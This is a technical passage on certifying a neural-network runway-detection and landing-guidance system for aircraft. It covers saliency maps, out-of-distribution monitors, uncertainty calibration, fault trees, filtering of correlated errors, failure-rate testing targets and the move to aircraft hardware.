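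Cima and colleagues expect engineers, regulators and accident investigators to use both kinds of explanation, and pilots to use only explanations of single outputs. Engineers and regulators need to know why the network should work in general, and have the time and training to study the data and the mathematics. They can also examine single outputs for faults, as with the snow.

An investigator starts from one event and may have months to study it. The prototype recorded its camera images and outputs, and the network's weights don't change in flight. An investigator with those recordings could therefore rerun the images and find which parts of them affected the output, though not necessarily why.

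A pilot has only seconds to judge the VLS's output, so the runway outline on the display is probably more useful than any account of the network's calculations. The pilot can compare the outline with the runway outside to see whether the answer looks right, although this does not explain how the network found it.

### How Balduzzi and colleagues made the saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced an output. Balduzzi and colleagues made these maps for one approach each at Brno, Buochs, and Valkaria, Florida, to check whether the extractor relied on the runway or on unrelated objects.

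They took a 128 by 128 pixel crop *x*, blurred a square of 8 by 8 pixels at position *u*, and ran the network on both versions. They then converted the two answers into poses and calculated the difference:

D(u) = pose(x) − pose(x with the square at *u* blurred)

The researchers blurred one part of the image at a time and made maps that coloured each position by how much the network's answer changed. Each map covers one quantity, such as glide slope or distance, at one moment in the approach. The researchers used blurring because a black square would make the image look less normal, which could itself cause errors.

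The network was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and edges, and to the horizon. The horizon is a sensible cue because the vanishing point of a level runway lies on the true horizon. But hills can raise the visible skyline above it, so relying on this cue could cause errors in mountainous country. At Buochs, as the aircraft got closer, the corners became less important and the runway's surroundings more important. One would hope for the opposite, since the runway is clearest at short range.

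Balduzzi and colleagues also compared larger blurs over each whole approach. If the network relied on the runway, blurring the runway should cause large errors, and blurring only the background should cause small ones. This held in most cases. They flagged several stretches for further examination, presumably because the pattern was weaker there:

- at Brno, the glide slope from 34 to 26 seconds before the threshold
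- at Buochs, the glide slope from 90 to 75 seconds and the lateral deviation from 53 to 43 seconds
- at Valkaria, the glide slope from 58 to 38 seconds, about a third of the approach shown.

### Why the maps are weak evidence

A saliency map can show that the network used the right part of the image, but not that it used that part correctly. At Brno, for example, the blurring tests came out largely as expected, but the network's errors in the vanishing point's height were much larger than at the other familiar airports. Cima and colleagues reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that is meant to show the same limitation, using maps for "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog.

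Cima and colleagues describe tests of methods that map which parts of an image influenced a network's output. Researchers compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or were trained on shuffled labels. Several popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which traces an output back through the network and keeps only the positive influences. A simpler gradient method and Grad-CAM passed.

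Blurring is less open to this criticism because it measures a change in the network's output, but it can miss a cue that has a substitute. If the network could use either a hangar or a row of trees to estimate distance, blurring either one alone would change the output little, so both would look unimportant. The colours also show only relative importance within a map, so blurring a pale area could still shift the estimated pose by an amount that matters.

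Cima and colleagues warn that people tend to see what they expect in such pictures, and they call for setting precise requirements in advance. Balduzzi and colleagues stated what they expected but didn't set a limit on how much the background could affect the pose. They also chose three approaches to familiar runways and published no maps for the excluded runways, where the errors were largest. Their explanation that the network had memorised parts of its training runways therefore remains untested.

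## How would the system notice that its network should not be trusted?

The runway extractor returns six numbers for any image it receives, even one with no runway in it. During the Florida flights, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges. Learning assurance limits the network's average error on images from its operating conditions, but not on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data on which developers established the network's performance. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the network could behave in any way on such inputs. They would rather the system report that it can't guarantee its performance than display untrustworthy guidance. The system does this through runtime monitoring, the checks during operation that determine whether the network's output may be used.

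### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can't directly check whether the images received in flight follow the same distribution as those used in development. Cima and colleagues point out that one colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't look like anything a camera would record. Nobody can describe exactly which combinations are possible views from an aircraft within its operating limits.

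Detectors therefore reduce an image *x* to a few features π(x) and compare these with the features of the development images. Unusual features show that the image is unusual, but a detector can miss an unusual image whose features are ordinary. For example, a river in good light can have the same brightness and contrast as a runway. Every detector is thus a statistical test with two error rates, the share of good images it rejects and the share of bad ones it accepts.

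Engineers can choose from several families of features:

- **Operating parameters**, such as altitude, location and time of day. They relate directly to the requirements but cover only the conditions that somebody listed.
- **Image quality metrics**, such as brightness, contrast (how much the grey values vary) and entropy (how much texture the image has). For traffic detection, Cima and colleagues suggest also measuring them on parts of the image, because a normal average can hide a region where the network would miss an aircraft.
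- **Learned summaries**, for instance from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. These can capture patterns that nobody described, but people find them harder to interpret.
- **Signals from the working network**, such as its confidence or the disagreement between several copies of it.

Adjusting an unsuitable image doesn't make it suitable. For example, brightening a very dark image returns its brightness metric to the permitted range, but the image may still lack detail that a properly exposed one would contain.

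### Where the monitors sit in the VLS

Balduzzi and colleagues place monitors at several points. Before the network runs, conventional software compares a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors with the operating limits, and checks the image quality metrics. It can also use the runway database to determine whether any runway could be in view. After the extractor runs, another monitor checks the uncertainty of the six numbers. The pose filter also estimates its own uncertainty, and the system can report an unhealthy status if that grows too large.

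The later software uses a network's output only if the monitor accepts the image. At six images a second, one rejected image leaves a short gap that the filter can fill with a prediction. If the rejections continue, the guidance has to stop, and in the pilot-assistance version the pilot lands by eye.

### How the VLS scores an image

The extractor's monitor uses the combined uncertainty of the four network copies, which consists of the noise each copy estimates for the image and the spread between their outputs. A large spread may mean that the developers had too little data or defined the operating conditions wrongly.

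The software combines both parts into a table *V(x)* of variances and covariances for the six parameters. Some parameters are in pixels and others are angles, so it has to put them on a common scale. For each parameter *i*, the developers average the variance over all training images and take the square root, which gives a typical uncertainty σ̄ᵢ. The score is then

score(x) = ‖ Vᵢⱼ(x) / (σ̄ᵢ σ̄ⱼ) ‖

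where the bars stand for the 2-norm, a measure of the table's overall size. If the six uncertainties are uncorrelated, it equals the largest of the six scaled variances. As an illustration, an image with typical uncertainty in every parameter would score 1. If the standard deviation of the left-right angle were three times its typical value, the score would be 9.

The monitor rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the training scores, so the monitor would reject at least 1% of the training images.

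Because the score includes both kinds of uncertainty, a hazy runway within the operating limits can score as high as an object that wasn't in the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues mention an alternative score that uses only the disagreement between the copies, but they didn't test it.

### The test on false detections

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the monitor on abnormal images, using crops from flights in which the runway detector had marked something that wasn't a runway. They expect such crops to be the main type of out-of-distribution input for the extractor. They used the validation images as the normal ones and give results for three thresholds.

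| Threshold, as a multiple of the 99th percentile of training scores | Recall: share of valid images accepted | Precision: share of accepted images that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

The figures make sense if a positive result is an accepted image, which is the definition used in the column headings here. Their text instead treats an alarm as the positive result, which would make recall the share of abnormal images caught. That share can't rise with the threshold, because a higher threshold produces fewer alarms, but the reported recall does rise.

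They chose 0.66 because it gives the highest product of recall and precision. At that setting, the monitor rejects 3.6% of valid images. They don't report the share of false detections it catches, which matters more for safety. That share can't be calculated from precision alone, because precision also depends on how many false detections the test contained, but comparing two rows gives a lower limit. For every 1,000 valid images, the highest threshold let through about 140 false detections and the chosen one about 14. The test must have contained at least those 140, so the chosen threshold stopped at least 90% of the false detections.

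This is a good result for crops without a runway, although it may slightly overstate performance because the researchers chose the threshold on the same images. Balduzzi and colleagues also list images from excluded environments and images with aberrations as suitable test cases, but they report no results for them. The mistakes they illustrate are all valid runways that the monitor rejected, which were hard to see, very distant or very close. They show none of the false detections that the monitor accepted, which would be more useful for judging the danger. The flights add no evidence because this check was switched off.

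The validation images also included the excluded runways, where the extractor's errors were largest. If the test used all six validation sets, the monitor rejected about 430 of 12,000 images. Even if all of these were among the 2,000 images of excluded runways, the monitor accepted nearly four-fifths of that set. This is correct by the definition of OOD, since an unfamiliar runway is within the operating conditions, but it means the extractor's answer can be inaccurate on an image the monitor accepts.

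### Are the stated uncertainties correct?

A monitor based on uncertainty works only if the uncertainty rises when the network is likely to be wrong. Engineers can check the calibration of a network that sorts objects into categories. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that neural networks tended to be well calibrated and a 2017 finding that newer, larger ones no longer were. Engineers can often correct this after training with Platt scaling, which uses validation data to fit a simple adjustment. But Cima and colleagues caution that an uncertainty the network has learned to predict is meaningful only for data similar to its training data.

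The extractor outputs quantities, so Balduzzi and colleagues use the normalized errors described earlier (each error divided by the standard deviation the system reported). These should follow a standard normal distribution. To check this, the researchers sort them and make a quantile plot, which plots each error against the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. If the reported uncertainties are correct, the points lie on the line y = x. A flatter line means that the system overstates its uncertainty, a shifted line means that its answers are biased, and bent ends mean that the largest errors are more or less common than in a normal distribution.

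These plots examine one parameter at a time. The squared Mahalanobis distance combines all six and allows for the correlations between them:

d² = (γ − γ̂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (γ − γ̂)

Here γ holds the true parameters and γ̂ the estimates. If the reported uncertainties are correct, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, so it averages 6 and exceeds 12.6 in only 5% of cases. If a system reported twice the correct standard deviation for every parameter, d² would be a quarter as large and average 1.5.

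On the validation images, the distances for a single copy of the network fitted the expected distribution well. For the four copies together, the distances were clearly too small, so the system overstated its uncertainty when it included the spread between copies. The mean squares of the normalized errors, calculated from the means and standard deviations given earlier, add up to about 2.5, whereas correct uncertainties would give 6. The reported standard deviations were therefore roughly one and a half times as large as they should have been.

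Balduzzi and colleagues had expected the spread to be too small, because networks with the same design and training data should agree too closely. They suggest that the large spread may be a sign that the models are unstable. They propose using more copies of the network, rescaling the uncertainties afterwards or investigating the cause. Overstating every uncertainty by the same factor wouldn't affect the OOD score, which is divided by the typical uncertainty, but it would affect the filter, which uses the values themselves.

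Averages can also hide the opposite error in the images that matter most, such as the understated uncertainties on the excluded runways. The figures for those runways may not include the spread between copies, so the full system could have done better there. The published plots don't show whether it did, because they pool all the validation images.

### When abnormal images are rare

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if abnormal images are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 frames are abnormal, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 9.5 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. With the VLS's false rejection rate of 3.6% and a 90% catch rate, about 2% would be correct.

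The VLS can drop a flagged image without warning the pilot, who would soon ignore the warnings if every such alarm produced one. The quality of the accepted images then matters more. In the 9% example, the monitor reduces the share of abnormal frames from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. It also rejects about five good images on a 90-second approach. Losing them would hardly matter if they were scattered, but they probably wouldn't be, because the monitor tends to reject images of distant and faint runways, which come in long runs. Balduzzi and colleagues accordingly describe their threshold as a compromise between resisting false detections and detecting runways from far away.

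### Does the monitor need assurance of its own?

Some engineers hope to avoid the difficulty of certifying a network by certifying its monitor instead. The standard ASTM F3269-17, written for unmanned aircraft, describes such a design. A complex function of unproven quality flies the aircraft, a trusted monitor supervises that function, and a switch hands control to a trusted recovery function if safety is at risk. Cima and colleagues discuss a taxiing system built this way, in which a network follows the runway's centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS places it too far from the line, if the network's output differs from that of conventional vision software, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar.

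Cima and colleagues accept that this can work but doubt that it can replace assurance of the network. A taxiing aircraft can simply brake, though stopping on a runway creates a hazard, and an aircraft on approach can't stop at all. The monitor may also need to be as complex as the network to recognize danger, in which case they would rather put that complexity into the main system. The switch can introduce new faults too, and they cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture. Even a perfect monitor would not improve a bad network, though it would reveal every failure.

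EASA and Daedalean conclude that the network, its tracker and its out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor together need a high assurance level, and that adding an outside monitor can't reduce it. They also want developers to calculate the probability that an OOD input goes undetected. Developers can do this only for the kinds of input they thought to collect, which excludes surprises such as a wet runway in sunshine.

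A learned monitor can also fail on the same images as the network. In the VLS, the score comes from the four copies it is supposed to check. Suppose the left-right angle is 10° and all four copies report 12° with a standard deviation of 0.1°. The combined variance is the same as if all four had correctly reported 10°, so the monitor would not detect the error. Balduzzi and colleagues cite research in which copies with different starting weights failed in different ways. The unexpectedly large spread also suggests that the VLS copies don't simply repeat one another. But the argument still needs evidence that they disagree when they are wrong, and Balduzzi and colleagues don't report how the score varies with the size of the error.

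In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared different monitors on the same runway detector. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from the LARD data set and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an error whenever the network missed the runway, drew its box too loosely or marked something else, which happened on 20.2% of the images.

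The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the operating limits. The second checked that brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges were within the range of the training images. The third examined values inside the network, just before its output, and rejected any outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejected images that were errors |
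|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors while rejecting 41% of all images; rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, citing the combined catch rate, but consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems. On their own, the first two monitors were barely better than chance at detecting errors, though they are meant to enforce limits, and a network may work well outside those limits.

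They then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of those errors. This supports the concern about shared failures, because the noise disturbed the same internal values that the monitor used. The monitor of image properties caught all the errors, but only because it rejected every image. Under a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the two monitors together caught 29% of the errors. The results come from one small network and fairly simple monitors, so they don't predict how the VLS would perform.

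Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the network's internal values only for the rest. They would also reclassify the VLS's uncertainty score as out-of-model-scope monitoring, because the score depends on the network's output, so an alarm could mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one. They argue that engineers should judge this kind of monitoring by how well it predicts errors. Balduzzi and colleagues planned simple image checks as well, but they report test results only for the uncertainty score.

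### Looking inside the network

Engineers might make better use of a network's internal values if they knew what those values represented. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. The researchers classed a pattern as content, such as runway edges or threshold markings, if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as the colours of one map provider, if it was concentrated in some of them.

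Their monitor accepts an image only if enough of the useful patterns are active. It needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those were content patterns. Given one crop with a runway and one without, it scored the runway crop higher about 96% of the time. The monitor is easier to review because an engineer can look at what activates each of the 34 patterns, which isn't possible with the spread between the outputs of four opaque networks. The geometric consistency check proposed in 2025 could complement the monitor by testing the network's output.

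The evidence is still preliminary. Valentin and colleagues found that 82% of their network's reliance was on content, but the figure was 80% for a version without pretraining, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels on test images, against 1.9 for the pretrained network. Reliance on content therefore didn't distinguish the better network from the worse one. The researchers also derived the patterns from the test images, so the images they held back to evaluate the monitor weren't entirely new to it.

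The abnormal images were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. Like the VLS test, this test mainly measures whether a monitor can tell that the runway is missing. It doesn't cover the confusion between parallel runways at Vero Beach, because the wrong runway also has edges and threshold markings and would probably activate the same patterns.

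## How do errors on single images become a risk to the aircraft?

Even with monitoring, the VLS will sometimes use an image that one of its networks has misread. A single mistake rarely matters, because the guidance draws on many images. To find out when mistakes do matter, engineers work backwards from their effects on the aircraft. In a functional hazard analysis, they list the system's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

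Balduzzi and colleagues give the VLS three functions: detecting a runway, providing guidance to it, and monitoring itself. They grade the failures for both use cases, although they include autonomous landing only as an example.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection stops, with or without a warning | Minor | Minor |
| System detects something that isn't a runway | Minor | Not listed |
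| System misses a runway in view | Minor | Not listed |
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring raises false alarms | Minor | Minor |

Many of the minor grades depend on the assumptions that a pilot uses the system only in daylight and good visibility, and that an autonomous aircraft has another way to land.

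Wrong guidance gets a more severe grade than missing guidance because a pilot can see when the display goes blank, while wrong guidance looks much like correct guidance. An autopilot would follow wrong guidance, possibly into the ground. If the guidance stopped, the autopilot would hold its attitude or altitude instead of continuing the approach. Without a warning, this is still hazardous because the aircraft is already low.

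The major grade for the pilot's version depends on the crew catching the error. Balduzzi and colleagues describe guidance that seems correct, then assume the crew will notice its erratic behaviour and correct the path. But a constant offset of half a degree wouldn't look erratic, and smoothing the output removes some of the jitter that might have alerted the pilot.

Losing a function can be as serious as getting misleading output from it. For the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues gave unannounced loss and misleading output the same grades, major in general and hazardous if another aircraft is on a collision course. A pilot can see that landing guidance is missing, but can't tell a traffic detector that has failed without warning from one that has found no traffic. Cima and colleagues also assumed that pilots keep looking out as carefully as they would without the system.

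### From severity to assurance level

The severity of each function's worst failure determines how rigorously engineers must develop that function. When the system advises a pilot, Balduzzi and colleagues assign level D to detection and level C to guidance and monitoring. When it lands the aircraft autonomously, guidance and monitoring go up to level A, but detection stays at D.

Level D for detection makes sense when a pilot sees a small picture of the detected object and can reject it, but it is hard to justify without a pilot. The system computes its guidance from the part of the image that the detector selects, so locking onto the wrong object could cause the catastrophic failure in the table. The level may have stayed low because the list for autonomous landing has no entry for a false detection. A full analysis would have to add that entry, then either raise the level or show that something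 else reliably catches the error.

Daedalean's *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* gives the same overall aims of level C for pilot aids in small aircraft and up to level A for full autonomy.

According to Cima and colleagues, CoDANN had already discussed how to divide assurance levels between a network and the components around it. CoDANN II calls for a high level for the network, tracker and monitor together, but its public edition omits the fault trees and the traffic detector's assigned level for confidentiality.

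Cima and colleagues also recommend keeping the learned part as small as possible. In both systems, the networks process one image at a time and conventional software handles everything that depends on time. This makes the networks easier to analyse, but the safety of the final output then depends heavily on how the software combines their results.

In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) also want evidence that a learned component doesn't contribute to failures of the whole aircraft. They don't settle how to determine the component's criticality or how much evidence is enough for a given level.

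### Two fault trees

A fault tree has one failure at the top and branches down into its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure, engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate when all of them are rare. If several events must happen together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. For example, if guidance were wrong on 1 in 1,000 approaches and the warning failed in 1 in 100 of those cases, a pilot would get wrong guidance without a warning on 1 in 100,000 approaches.

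Balduzzi and colleagues drew fault trees for two failures that occurred in Florida. One is an unannounced loss of guidance, in which guidance stops and the system doesn't report it. Guidance can stop because the camera's light sensor fails, the software can't pre-process the image, or the system can't track the runway. Tracking fails if the detector loses a runway it had found, or if the network misses the runway on several images in a row. The prototype had no function for reporting a loss, so every interruption in Florida counted as unannounced.

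The other tree is for wrong guidance without a warning. Its causes include:

- the software extrapolates the runway's position because the detector has no current track
- the system locks on to the wrong runway, or on to something that isn't a runway
- the crew selects the wrong runway
- the database contains the wrong runway dimensions.

Only the database error actually happened, at Vero Beach, and its effect was small. Checking the image or the network's uncertainty wouldn't have caught it, because the image was normal and the network's output could have been perfectly accurate.

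The tree doesn't include the runway extractor misreading the correct runway as a cause. A general entry for incorrect derived quantities could cover this error, but it ought to have its own branch, since Balduzzi and colleagues devote most of their analysis to it. The trees also contain no probabilities. Balduzzi and colleagues list what the system requirements should limit, such as false detections per flight hour and the chance of missing a visible runway for more than *t* seconds, but they don't give the limits.

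### How the tracker changes the error rate

They do show how an error rate for single images would enter such a tree. The tracker locks on to a runway only after a set number of detections in a row, and gives it up only after a set number of misses in a row. Suppose the network misses the runway on a share *p* of images, independently each time. The chance of at least one run of *n* misses in *N* images is then roughly

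P ≈ N × (1 − p) × pⁿ

because a run can start at almost any image, and needs a detection followed by *n* misses. A five-minute track has 1,800 images. With *p* = 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.016 that the system loses its lock if it gives up after five misses. If it waits for ten, the probability falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The longer wait adds less than a second, but during that time the system extrapolates the runway's position, and extrapolation is one of the causes of wrong guidance in the other fault tree. Waiting longer therefore makes the milder failure rarer but can make the more serious one more likely.

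Requiring several detections also delays the first lock. The average number of images needed for *n* detections in a row is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 5, this is 5.84 images, or just under a second. The system could also miss a runway altogether. If a lock requires five detections and the network misses the runway in 10% of images, the chance of no lock in 50 images (about eight seconds) is roughly one in a million. If it misses the runway in 30% of images, the chance is about one in 37.

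False locks become rarer in a similar way. If the network marks a random spot in a fraction *q* of images, the chance that it does so in *n* consecutive images, with every mark inside a given region covering a fraction *A* of the picture, is at most (Aq)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.1, *A* = 0.01 and *n* = 5, that is 10⁻¹⁵.

This number is of little use for the false detections in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute these to the network mistaking real objects for runways, mainly because it had too little data and because they had set the detector to avoid missing runways. A river with two bridges, for example, stays in the same place and looks much the same in the next image, so requiring five detections in a row hardly helps.

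Misses come in runs too. Suppose the network still misses 10% of images, but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Even with a limit of ten misses, the chance of losing the lock within five minutes rises to about 99%, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if misses were independent. These runs correspond to an integrated autocorrelation time of 1.3 seconds, less than half of what Balduzzi and colleagues measured for the extractor's errors, so the assumption isn't extreme. They assume independent images "for simplicity" and say that a complete assessment would include the correlations.

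### Filtering the position

Once the system has a lock, the errors that matter are those in the aircraft's estimated position. Balduzzi and colleagues studied these errors by simulation. Starting from a known flight path, they calculated the six runway parameters that a perfect network would output at each moment and added random errors based on the validation results. They then converted the parameters into poses and compared these with the true path. Once the error distributions are known, an engineer can simulate thousands of approaches this way with almost no effort.

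Two approaches, each starting 3 km out, illustrate the method in both single runs and sets of 20. One is a straight 3° descent, and the other swings about 200 m sideways twice, with a glide slope between 4.5° and 5.5°.

| Processing | Straight approach | Curved approach |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Noisy pose, but fairly small errors in altitude and lateral deviation | Very large errors in altitude and lateral deviation |
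| Hull moving average over 2 seconds | Less noise, no visible lag | Less noise, but some outliers in glide slope, altitude and distance |
| Kalman filter | Much less noise, no large outliers | Much less noise, no large outliers |

The geometry of the approach strongly affects the unfiltered result. The network's errors came from the same distribution on both approaches, but the conversion to a pose magnified them much more on the curved one.

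A moving average reduces noise by combining recent values, but the result lags behind the aircraft. The Hull version mostly cancels this lag. It takes a weighted average (WMA) over the last *t* images, with the newest counting most, and another over half as many:

HMA = WMA( 2 × WMA(t/2) − WMA(t), √t )

The shorter average lags less, so doubling it and subtracting the longer one extrapolates towards the present. The outer average then smooths the result over √t images. At six images a second, a plain weighted average over two seconds lags by about 0.6 seconds, and the Hull average by less than 0.1. But the Hull average leaves more noise, a little over half of the original if the errors are independent, compared with about a third for the plain average. Neither average accounts for how an aircraft moves or how uncertain the network is about each image.

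The Kalman filter uses both. For a single quantity, such as distance, it corrects its prediction by a fraction *K* of the difference between the new measurement and the prediction:

K = P / (P + R)

where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the next image gives 1,030 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. Then *K* is 9/109, or about 0.08, and the estimate moves by only 2.5 m. One bad image does little harm.

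Balduzzi and colleagues publish these results as graphs, without numerical values for the remaining errors. They also leave out the filter's own uncertainty estimates, which a complete analysis would have to check. The simulation therefore supports choosing the Kalman filter over the other two options, but it doesn't establish how accurate the guidance is.

### Errors that last for seconds

The simulation drew a new, independent error for every image, but real errors persist for about three seconds. Their autocorrelation times were 3.09 seconds for the vanishing point's horizontal position, 3.52 for its vertical position, 3.36 for the inclination angle, 3.00 for the left-right angle and 2.72 for the bisector angle. Balduzzi and colleagues give no time for the distance to the threshold.

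Averaging several images reduces the error less when their errors are correlated. If each image gives the distance with a standard error of 10 m, the average of 20 images with independent errors has a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 m. But 20 images take only 3.3 seconds. If the correlation fades steadily, with an autocorrelation time of 3 seconds, they carry about as much information as two independent images, and the standard error is about 7.1 m. Assuming independence would understate the standard error by a factor of about three.

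The Kalman filter has the same weakness. In the example above, a single 30 m error moved the estimate by 2.5 m. If the next 17 images contained the same error and the filter kept giving measurements the same weight, the estimate would be about 24 m off after three seconds. The filter would also report too little uncertainty, because it would treat the 18 repeated errors as independent.

Cima and colleagues explain why some errors persist from one image to the next and others don't. Some are so isolated that changing a single pixel might correct the answer, so the network will probably get the next image right. Others occur because the scene is difficult or the training data had too few similar scenes, and these last as long as the aircraft is in that situation. Filters work well on the isolated errors. The persistent ones are more dangerous, and an average over all operating conditions can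 hide them.

A filter of this kind also assumes that the errors average zero. Learning assurance limits the average size of the errors, but small errors can still be systematic, as when a network's estimate is always 5 m too high. Balduzzi and colleagues consider the assumption valid for the VLS, despite the small biases in their results. Smoothing also couldn't have corrected the shift in glide slope from the runway they left out.

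They suggest investigating what causes the correlation, including it in the analysis, or using a filter designed for correlated errors. Another option is to add sensors that make different errors. A shadow on the runway, for example, doesn't affect an accelerometer. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* describes a European and Japanese project, VISION, that combined a camera with inertial sensors and satellite navigation in one Kalman filter. Daedalean had ruled out adding sensors by basing the pose on images alone.

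### What testing would have to show

Suppose engineers ignore the internal workings and simply count dangerous failures. As with error-free test images, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure at a failure rate of *p* is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309 sets targets for large aeroplanes as average probabilities per flight hour. The FAA's advisory circular AC 23.1309-1E sets looser targets for the simplest small aeroplanes, which have a single piston engine and weigh up to 6,000 pounds, such as the Cessna 182 used in the flight tests.

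| Severity | Target, large aeroplanes | Hours without failure | Target, simplest small aeroplanes | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |

If an aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, these are also the numbers of approaches needed. Daedalean's data-collection flights in Florida made about seven approaches an hour, and at that rate 30,000 approaches would take roughly 4,300 flight hours. A manufacturer with several aircraft could do that, so direct testing could in principle support the advisory version on a small aeroplane. Testing against the catastrophic target for the same aeroplane would take one aircraft about 49 years of flying day and night, and testing against the target for large aeroplanes would take about 49,000 years.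 Any change to the network would mean starting the count again, unless the developers could show that the earlier flights still applied.

Defenders of learning assurance can fairly reply that nobody tests conventional flight software this way either. Engineers use the numerical targets mainly for random failures, such as a broken sensor, and rely on the assurance level to control design errors in software. A network doesn't fit either category neatly. Cima and colleagues treat it as a sensor with a measurable error rate, which engineers can put into a fault tree. But a broken sensor fails at random, whereas a network with fixed weights will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, as faulty software would. Applicants need evidence of very low error rates if they treat the network as a sensor, or a development process that justifies the same confidence if they treat it as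 software. Some of the strictest parts of the existing software process, such as tracing and code coverage, provide little information about the weights.

The other reply is that the network doesn't have to meet the target alone. Suppose wrong guidance occurs on 1 in 1,000 approaches, a monitor misses 1 in 100 of those cases, and a pilot or an independent system misses 1 in 100 of the cases the monitor missed. The combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per approach. Engineers could test each layer separately, using about 3,000 approaches for the guidance and 300 cases of wrong guidance for each of the other two layers. Aviation normally reaches such low probabilities by combining layers in this way, and it is the best answer to the testing problem.

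The figure of 10⁻⁷, however, depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose glare from a wet runway occurs on 1 in 1,000 landings, and on those landings the network, the monitor and the pilot each have a 50% chance of failing. All three then fail together on about 1 in 8,000 landings, more than a thousand times the intended rate. If the separate tests included no such glare, their results would still support 10⁻⁷.

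For autonomous landing, Balduzzi and colleagues require an independent function that cross-checks the guidance against other sensors. Satellite navigation is the obvious choice, but the VLS is meant as a backup for it, so a GPS failure would remove the cross-check just when the aircraft most needed the camera. A radio altimeter could measure height above the ground, but it wouldn't show whether the aircraft was lined up with the right runway.

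## Does the evidence still hold when the network runs on aircraft hardware?

The error rates in a fault tree have to describe the version of the network that runs on the aircraft, but developers usually measure them on another version. They train and test the network in what Cima and colleagues call the learning environment, typically computers with graphics processing units (GPUs) and general-purpose software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. In flight, the network runs in the inference environment, where it only has to produce outputs, but must do so on time and on hardware and software that an authority can approve. CoDANN II examines what can change when the network moves from one environment to the other.

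Developers could use the same equipment in development and in flight, but Cima and colleagues consider this unlikely. They estimate that an object detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second needs about 10 trillion operations a second and can have 100 million parameters. In 2021 they judged CPUs with certification evidence too slow for the detector but suitable for the tracker. GPUs are fast enough but hard to get approved. Engineers can also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic they configure after manufacture, or pay more up front for a custom chip. Either chip would probably also need a model compiler, which turns the network into instructions the chip can run.

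### Where the outputs can change

A network is a mathematical function, but each computer carries it out slightly differently. Engineers usually export the trained network to a neutral format, such as ONNX, and import it into the environment where it will run. An operation with the same name in the training and target environments may treat the edges of an image differently or have different default settings. Engineers also have to switch off functions that serve only training, such as dropout, which disables random parts of the network to reduce overfitting.

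Even a faithful conversion can change the network's output, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Parallel processors split long sums among many units and can combine the parts in different orders. Software libraries also contain several versions of the same operation and may use whichever runs fastest on the chip.

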